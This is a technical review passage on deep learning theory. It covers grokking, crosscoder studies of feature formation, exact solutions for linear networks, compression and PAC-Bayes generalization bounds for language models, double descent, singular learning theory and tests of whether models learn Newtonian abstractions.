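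Varma and colleagues' account of grokking suggests why language models gain most abilities without a visible drop in the loss. In their account, grokking is sudden because the small task has only two groups of circuits, one that forms fast and is inefficient and one that forms slowly and is efficient. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably form at many different speeds, so many small drops at different times would add up to a smooth loss curve.

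### Following features through pretraining

Researchers have to track individual features to see the separate changes. In an early example, McGrath and colleagues probed checkpoints of the game-playing program AlphaZero and found, as Nanda and colleagues report, that it acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

Researchers using probes must choose the concepts in advance. Two 2025 studies of language models instead used *crosscoders*, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several checkpoints at once. Each entry represents a feature, with one strength shared across checkpoints and a separate direction for each. A direction of almost zero length suggests the feature doesn't exist yet at that checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues found that most features begin to form around one point in training,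 and more complex ones tend to form later. Before that point, the model seems mainly to learn simple statistics of the text. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut also measured when each feature begins to affect the model's performance on grammatical tasks. Some features remained after they appeared, while others disappeared.

The crosscoder is a learned dictionary, so the problems of splitting and absorption apply here too. A feature for France that seems to vanish halfway through training may have become part of several narrower features. Neurons avoid this problem because they exist at every checkpoint. Under Cammarata's hypothesis of recursive generalization, a neuron extends over time from one pattern to neighbouring ones. But all these methods describe the order of events in completed training runs without explaining why one feature came before another.

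### Simple networks with exact solutions

For some very simple networks, the order follows from an equation. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analysed a *linear* network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its weights still change in a complicated way during training.

The inputs in Yang and colleagues' experiment are objects that are either square or round and either red or blue. They test whether the hidden layer comes to represent shape in the same way for both colours. They calculate the difference between the hidden vectors for a red square and a red circle, do the same for blue, and use the cosine similarity of the two differences as a score for abstraction. If the difference is (2, 1) for red and (2, −1) for blue, the two share the part (2, 0), while the other part changes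 sign with the colour, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that shape has a single direction whatever the colour, so a probe trained to tell red squares from red circles would also use the right direction for blue ones.

The strength λ of each distinction in the hidden layer changes at the rate

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

Here x is how strongly the distinction shows in the inputs, y is how strongly it shows in the required outputs, and γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is weaker. Because of the λ on the top line, a weak distinction grows slowly at first and then rapidly, as the two attention heads do together. The time needed to reach a given strength is inversely proportional to xy, so among distinctions that start equally weak, the network learns those with larger xy first. If xy is four times as large for one distinction as for another, it takes a quarter of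 the time.

Once λ is large, the equation is approximately dλ/dt = 2xy/(γλ), which makes λ² grow in proportion to xy. So when the combined value xy for the colour-dependent part is 4% of the value for shape, its strength in the hidden layer ends up at √0.04, or 20%, of that for shape. The final score is then

(1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

If either the inputs or the required outputs contain no colour-dependent part, the score reaches 1. Adding layers also raises the score when the outputs are more abstract than the inputs. Suppose the inputs have a score of 0 and the outputs 0.92, which is one way of getting the 4%. A single hidden layer then has a score of 0.67, while the last of four hidden layers has a score of 0.86.

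The score partway through training can be a misleading guide to the final score. When the starting weights are very small, the representation of shape becomes strong while the colour-dependent part has hardly begun to grow, so the score rises almost to 1 and later falls. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the score stays near 1. If training stopped during this period, the representation would be almost perfectly abstract, but further training would have made it less abstract.

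Small convolutional image networks matched several of the theory's predictions, even though they break many of its assumptions. Their highest score was lower with larger starting weights, and their final score was higher with more layers. Yang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, ReLU and a smoother nonlinear function can't raise a positive score and generally lower it. They tested this in the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from one MLP layer before reading the activations. The scores rose for all 18 language pairs tested, though probes became only about one percentage point more accurate.

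### What the theory leaves out of a transformer

Several of the assumptions fail in a language model. The theory uses squared error, whereas language models train on the logarithm of a probability. It assumes the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. It also assumes training follows the gradient exactly, without Adam, but Sager and colleagues' results show that the learning rule can change which neurons end up in a circuit. The results for nonlinear functions hold for networks with two layers and infinitely many neurons. With ReLU, the final score also depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs than the linear equations predict.

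The data are also much tidier than text. They contain only two concepts, every combination is equally common, and the distinctions don't overlap. In text, the Eiffel Tower nearly always appears with France, and thousands of other concepts depend on one another in similar ways.

The solved equations leave out attention, which may be their largest gap. In them, each distinction grows independently of the others. But an induction head only becomes useful once another head supplies the information it needs, and a feature for Texas can't help to produce "Austin" until later layers can use it. A theory of circuits would have to describe how learning one part makes it useful to learn another.

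### What counts as one circuit

No current theory can use a large model's data and architecture to predict which circuits the model will form. The theory of circuit efficiency is the closest in aim, but Varma and colleagues had to know the addition circuit before they could measure its efficiency. They also say they can't explain why generalising circuits form slowly.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argues that the difficulty begins with the word "circuit". It suggests that training might remove most of what is there at the start and leave the useful circuits ("prune"), or that circuits might build up from something that had no clear parts ("precipitate"). Studies of modular addition give some support to both. Sager and colleagues saw neurons drop out during the delay, while Nanda and colleagues saw the waves grow stronger over thousands of epochs.

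The author began with a Darwinian view in which circuits compete and training selects among them, then came to think that this view skips the hardest part, because it is unclear what units training selects. The network that adds modulo 113 has five frequencies, each with its own group of neurons and able to produce a rough answer. Varma and colleagues treat all five as one circuit with one efficiency, while Zhong and colleagues describe circles like these as several copies of an algorithm that correct one another's errors. If each frequency is a separate unit, the five compete for weight with one another as well as with the memorised answers, and a theory would have to predict how many survive. That question doesn't arise if the whole set is the unit.

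CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes finding the parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together and calling those a circuit. The essay presents this as an incomplete sketch. In the small network, all five frequencies were necessary by the end of training, since removing any one raised the loss, but that doesn't show whether training selected them one at a time or as a set.

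## Why learned circuits work on new data

The same neural network can learn either real patterns or pure noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label, so one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a frog, and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

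| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new images after true labels | After random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| MLP with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Every network matched the labels of at least 99.8% of its training images, whether those labels were true or random. On new images, the networks trained on random labels inevitably did no better than the 10% expected from guessing, since random labels contain nothing that carries over to new images. We still need to explain why the networks trained on true labels didn't simply memorise them too, since they clearly could have.

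The experiment rules out any explanation based only on the architecture, the number of weights or the optimiser, because these were the same in both cases. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so the measure gives no useful guarantee about their accuracy on new data. Deliberate restraints on training, such as weight decay and random cropping of the images, don't explain the difference either. Removing both lowered the Inception network's accuracy on new images only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

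When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the random labels. An explanation of why networks work on new data therefore has to involve the training data and identify something that differs between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

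### A guarantee from compression

One thing that differs is how briefly someone could describe the trained network. Suppose a network fits into a file of K bits, in a format chosen before anyone saw the training data. For a single network also chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n independent examples is lower than its true error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). There are 2^K possible files, so the probability that any of them is misleading by more than t is at most 2^K times as large. Setting this probability to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

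gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The gap is the error rate on new examples minus the error rate on the training examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound depends on K as follows:

| What the file contains | K | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |
| Enough to reproduce 50,000 random labels | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| A very compressible network | 5,000 | 0.19 |

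An error rate can't exceed 1, so the first two bounds rule nothing out. Researchers call such bounds *vacuous*. The third bound guarantees that if that network makes no errors in training, it will be wrong on at most 19% of new images from the same source.

The middle row shows why the random-label experiment doesn't refute this approach. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 166,000. Anyone with the images can recover the list by running a network that reproduces the labels, so the network's file can almost never be much smaller than the list. This minimum doesn't apply to a network trained on true labels, because those labels depend on the images in a regular way.

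*PAC-Bayes* bounds are more general. They replace K ln 2 with a term that depends on how probable the network is under a *prior*, a probability distribution over networks that is fixed in advance. The bound still holds if the prior is poor, but it is looser. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that a PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

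### Bounds for language models

Text violates two of the formula's assumptions, because the tokens in a document depend on one another and the loss −ln p has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds despite this, but only for models compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of whole documents as examples, which made n vastly larger. At each position, they compared the loss on the actual next token with the average loss over random redraws of that token after the same text. These differences average out much as independent errors do. To cap the loss, they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing.

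They applied the bound to versions of the LLaMA 2 models stored at two bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. According to the bound, the model with 7 billion weights picks the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, and the one with 70 billion at most 58.3%. The larger model's guarantee is weaker because its file is ten times as large.

These guarantees cover new next tokens only when the preceding text is already in the dataset. They apply to other ways an existing text could have continued, whereas the puzzle of generalisation is mostly about sentences nobody has written yet. Lotfi and colleagues found that the quantity they bound correlates closely with GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks, but a correlation across a few models does not guarantee that a model will generalise to new sentences.

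Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, later derived a bound that became tighter as models grew. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computing. In a typical case, the bound limited the loss on new tokens to about 1.8 above the training loss, which was about 2. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11.

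Finzi and colleagues used *prequential coding* to estimate how much information a model had absorbed. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's predictions, both train their networks on that batch, and they repeat this for each later batch. Encoding a token takes as many units as its loss, so the total code length is the area under the loss curve. If three equal batches take 5, 3 and 2 units, and the final network could encode each in 2, then the remaining 10 − 6 = 4 units estimate what the network learned. In the models they measured, this amount grew only as about the square root of the number of weights.

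The leftover cost is somewhat useful as a warning sign during training. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that it correlated with the generalisation error of image classifiers at 0.9 or higher and could be calculated without separate test data. But no one could rebuild the network from this difference alone.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code that does rebuild a network. A student network generates candidate training texts, a teacher network selects one, and the sender transmits only that candidate's number. This takes very few bits when the two networks already make similar predictions. The code therefore spends no bits on random details of the training text that don't affect what the student learns. It needed only about one bit per weight for language models trained at the efficient ratio,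 and it gave the tightest generalization bounds so far for models with billions of weights. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones compressed to smaller files.

That last result is good evidence that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, where only the change to the weights needs to be described.

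However, we can't tell from a bound which mechanism the file contains. The Clock and Pizza networks from the previous section both add perfectly, but in different ways. If they compressed to the same size, they would get the same guarantee. The bound also applies to a network only after it has been trained. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain *why*.

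### Is there anything mysterious left?

Wilson thinks the mystery is greatly exaggerated: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." The main exhibit is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, which Wilson fits by minimising

misfit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty on the coefficient wⱼ grows with the power j. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial uses only its first two terms, because a line fits well and incurs the smallest penalty. If the data are noise, it uses the high powers to fit them. It can therefore memorise anything, yet it generalises well from simple data, like the networks of Zhang and colleagues. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, a preference that rules nothing out. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still classifies new images reasonably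 well.

The example shows that a model can fit noise and still generalise, so textbooks that treat a perfect fit as a sign of failure are wrong. But Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for low powers into the formula by hand, and nobody writes a preference for reusable circuits into a language model. It is harder to explain where the language model's preference comes from.

Wilson largely agrees, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly, and why neural networks are so good at learning their own representations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call mysterious. Zhang and colleagues repeated in 2021 that deep learning still requires rethinking generalisation. If they mean that existing mathematics is incompatible with the results, Wilson has the better case, but nobody has yet derived the results from how networks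 learn.

### Short solutions and double descent

Gradient descent itself may be one source of the preference. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and we train a linear model on two examples. The input (1, 1) has the correct output, 2. The input (1, 1.01) should have the output 2.01, but a measurement error makes it 2.1.

| Model | Weights that fit exactly | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
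| Two weights | (−8, 10) | 12 |
| Three weights, smallest solution | (1.00, 1.00, 0.09) | 3.00 |

With two weights, only one solution fits both examples, and a small error in the data makes it very inaccurate. The second model has a third feature, which is 1 for the second example and 0 for the other inputs. Infinitely many solutions now fit both examples exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights uses the third weight to fit the measurement error and predicts the correct answer, 3, for the new input.

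Gradient descent finds this smallest solution if the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to all of those inputs. Any other exact solution contains such a component, which makes it larger without improving the fit. Zhang and colleagues used this to argue that training can limit complexity without an explicit penalty.

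The example also shows the idea behind *double descent*. As a model gets more weights, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. At the peak, few solutions fit the training data, so fitting its noise distorts the model. Beyond the peak, many solutions fit, and the preference among them starts to matter. Wilson traces reports of the effect back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model.

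I made the third feature unusually convenient, because

 it absorbs the measurement error and affects nothing else. In a real model, many extra features each absorb a little of the noise, and the result is only sometimes this harmless. The proof about gradient descent also fails for networks with several layers, where the smallest solution isn't always the one that training finds. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

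### Flat regions and random guesses

The preference for simple functions may instead come mainly from the network and only slightly from the optimiser. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes the proposal that random weights already tend to produce simple functions. If most of the weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions, almost any search will find one.

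Wilson cites a test in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, so gradient descent isn't necessary for generalisation, at least in networks small enough for guessing to work. But guessing is infeasible for large models, so the test can't show how much their generalisation depends on the optimiser. A bias towards simple functions also helps only if the data suit it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states that we should expect a low error when a function the network already favours fits the data.

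Solutions that fill a large region of weight space tend to be *flat*, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Flat solutions need less precise weights, so they fit into smaller files, which connects them to the compression bounds. The usual measure of flatness is the curvature of the loss, but curvature can change even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose a network computes v × ReLU(w × x) and is trained to output 1 when x is 1, with loss (vw − 1)². The weights w = 1, v = 1 and w = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the largest curvature, 2(w² + v²), is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Since the two pairs perform identically on any data, curvature can't fully explain why networks work on new data.

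Gradient descent limits the curvature of the loss. If the loss is ½cw², where c is the curvature and w is a weight, a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 25, the factor is −1.5, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum in ever larger steps. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe experiments in which the curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there, because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Theories of this effect now predict the path of the weights closely. Yet Simon and colleagues list as open questions how the limit on curvature affects the features a network learns and why it sometimes improves generalisation.

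### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with a better measure of how much space a solution occupies. It measures how fast the volume of weights with a loss below some limit shrinks as we lower that limit. For example, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 span a width of 0.02 if the loss is w² and 0.2 if it is w⁴. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first width by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10.

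In general, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where ε is the allowed excess loss. The exponent λ, the *learning coefficient*, is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. In a standard statistical model, every parameter adds ½ to λ. In a neural network, many changes to the weights don't affect the loss, so λ can be far below half the number of weights. Rescaling w and v as above doesn't change λ.

The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a spread of possible weights and asks which region has the most probability after n examples. To a good approximation, that is the region with the lowest value of

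nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose solution A is simple but slightly inaccurate, with L = 0.01 and λ = 10, while solution B is exact but more complex, with L = 0 and λ = 100.

| Examples | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 691 | A |
| 10,000 | 192 | 921 | A |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 1,151 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 1,382 | B |

The preference switches from A to B at about 104,000 examples. The penalty for A's small error grows with every example, while the penalty for B's extra complexity grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. More data can therefore abruptly change which solution is preferred, even though neither solution has changed, as in the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking.

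In 2023, Lau and colleagues introduced a method for estimating λ for a trained network. The method moves the weights randomly near the trained solution, measures how much the loss rises on average, and multiplies that rise by n/ln n. If the average rise is 0.001 with a million examples, the estimate is about 72.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model. They used turning points in the curve to divide training into stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then formed the two kinds of head that make up the induction circuit. This is one of the few direct links between a statistical measure and a known circuit. But λ is a single number for the whole network, so the researchers needed other tests to find out what the model learned in each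 stage.

The Bayesian theory also doesn't describe gradient descent. It describes where the probability would lie if we could sample from all possible weights, while gradient descent follows one path and may never reach the most probable region. The switch in the table also happens as the number of examples grows, not as training continues on the same examples. Chen and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of change in the toy model of superposition that produced the pentagon. Training often moved in steps from simple arrangements with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. This is consistent with the theory, but they observed the similarity rather than deriving it. Simon and colleagues consider the Bayesian approach a promising way to reach their own goal with different tools.

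### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

All of these theories use loss to measure how well a network has learned, but a network can reach a low loss without finding the abstraction people hoped for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If what the model had learned was organised around Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², it should have learned this task easily.

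It did not. The researchers used a program to find a formula for the forces the model predicted. The formula was physically meaningless and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers ran a similar test on models trained on the game Othello, and these models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that such a model represents the board, because a network can contain information without relying on it when it learns something new.

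One reply is that the orbit model never needed forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that sees a long stretch of an orbit can simply continue the ellipse. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this idea. With some changes to the training setup, a transformer that could see a long history learned to fit ellipses, while one that could see only the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian forces. This makes sense, because the next position is approximately

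2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions must compute the acceleration, and therefore the force. So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not a general limit of transformers. But the reply also supports their main point, since accurate predictions alone didn't determine which of the two descriptions the network would learn.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

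*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with nearly identical outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. The others had the same architecture but were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

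In the bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or alter the eyes while the rest of the picture stayed sensible. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network separately computes parts that belong together and mixes parts that should be independent. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make it harder for these models to learn new things or be creative.

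The comparison puts gradient descent at quite a disadvantage, because the trained network saw every pixel of its one picture and so had no new data to generalise to and little reason to reuse anything. Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing networks whose variants looked interesting, which favours networks that change in sensible ways. Large language models learn from varied data, and their shared features for one concept in several languages are evidence against complete fracturing. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that their findings extend to large models, but their pictures do prove the narrower claim that the same output can come from an orderly or a disorderly network.

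Compression bounds concern a network's weights, while other research concerns how much information its activations keep about the input. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, added a trainable bottleneck layer to a small network that predicts time series. Without it, the network fitted its training data but failed on rotated versions of the same systems and on new ones. However, the best bottleneck was as wide as the input, so a narrower one wasn't better. Only the bottleneck and the final readout were trained, so the benefit may have come mainly from letting the network learn a representation at all. Rajpal and Goodman also cite earlier work in which networks generalised without compressing their inputs.

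### From a single number to a mechanism

Simon and colleagues, the clearest optimists about a general theory, expect a "learning mechanics" that would describe training much as physics describes motion, using averages and simple laws instead of following every weight. They point to networks with exact solutions, the predictable fall in loss with scale, and rules for choosing training settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one. These rules already save engineers a lot of trial and error.

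They also answer two objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory, and they reply that the most informative experiments only recently became possible and that other sciences took decades too. The other is that solvable networks are far too simple to explain language models, and they reply that partial theories are already useful. Both replies are reasonable, but support a theory of the loss and the training process more than a theory of what networks learn. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles even how fast the loss will fall as models grow.

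Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they hope that each will help the other. The statistical theories give one number for a whole network, such as its file size, its curvature or λ. Circuit studies describe particular parts, such as an induction head, but usually not how much those parts contribute to that number. To connect the two, researchers would need to calculate how much each circuit adds to the network's complexity and how much it reduces the loss, then show that gradient descent finds the combination of circuits that best balances the two. Simon and colleagues list as unsolved the more basic questions of whether networks minimise any precise kind of complexity and whether sparse features and circuits would follow if they did.

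*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a partial explanation by bounding the error on new data for a simplified model that uses only P concepts from a list of m. The bound includes a complexity term, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the concepts, which is at most P ln(em/P). With 1,000 concepts from a list of 16,000, this is about 3,800, far less than the number of weights in a typical language model. But the bound also adds a penalty for the simplified model's errors, and it doesn't account for how the concepts connect.

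The other result comes from the linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved exactly. They also derived how well a probe for shape, trained only on red objects, works on blue ones. Under simple assumptions about noise, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−sα)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the abstraction score from the previous section, and s measures how clearly the shapes differ among blue objects. If s is 2, the error is 2% for a perfectly abstract representation, 9% for a score of 0.67, and 50% for a score of 0. This links the data, the training process, the representation and performance on a new kind of input in a single calculation. It does so for two concepts and a probe, in a network with no attention and no circuits to speak of.

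Modular addition would be a good next test for a theory that links complexity to circuits. Zhong and colleagues found by experiment that changing how much attention depends on the input can switch a network from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock. Such a theory should predict where that switch happens before anyone trains the network.
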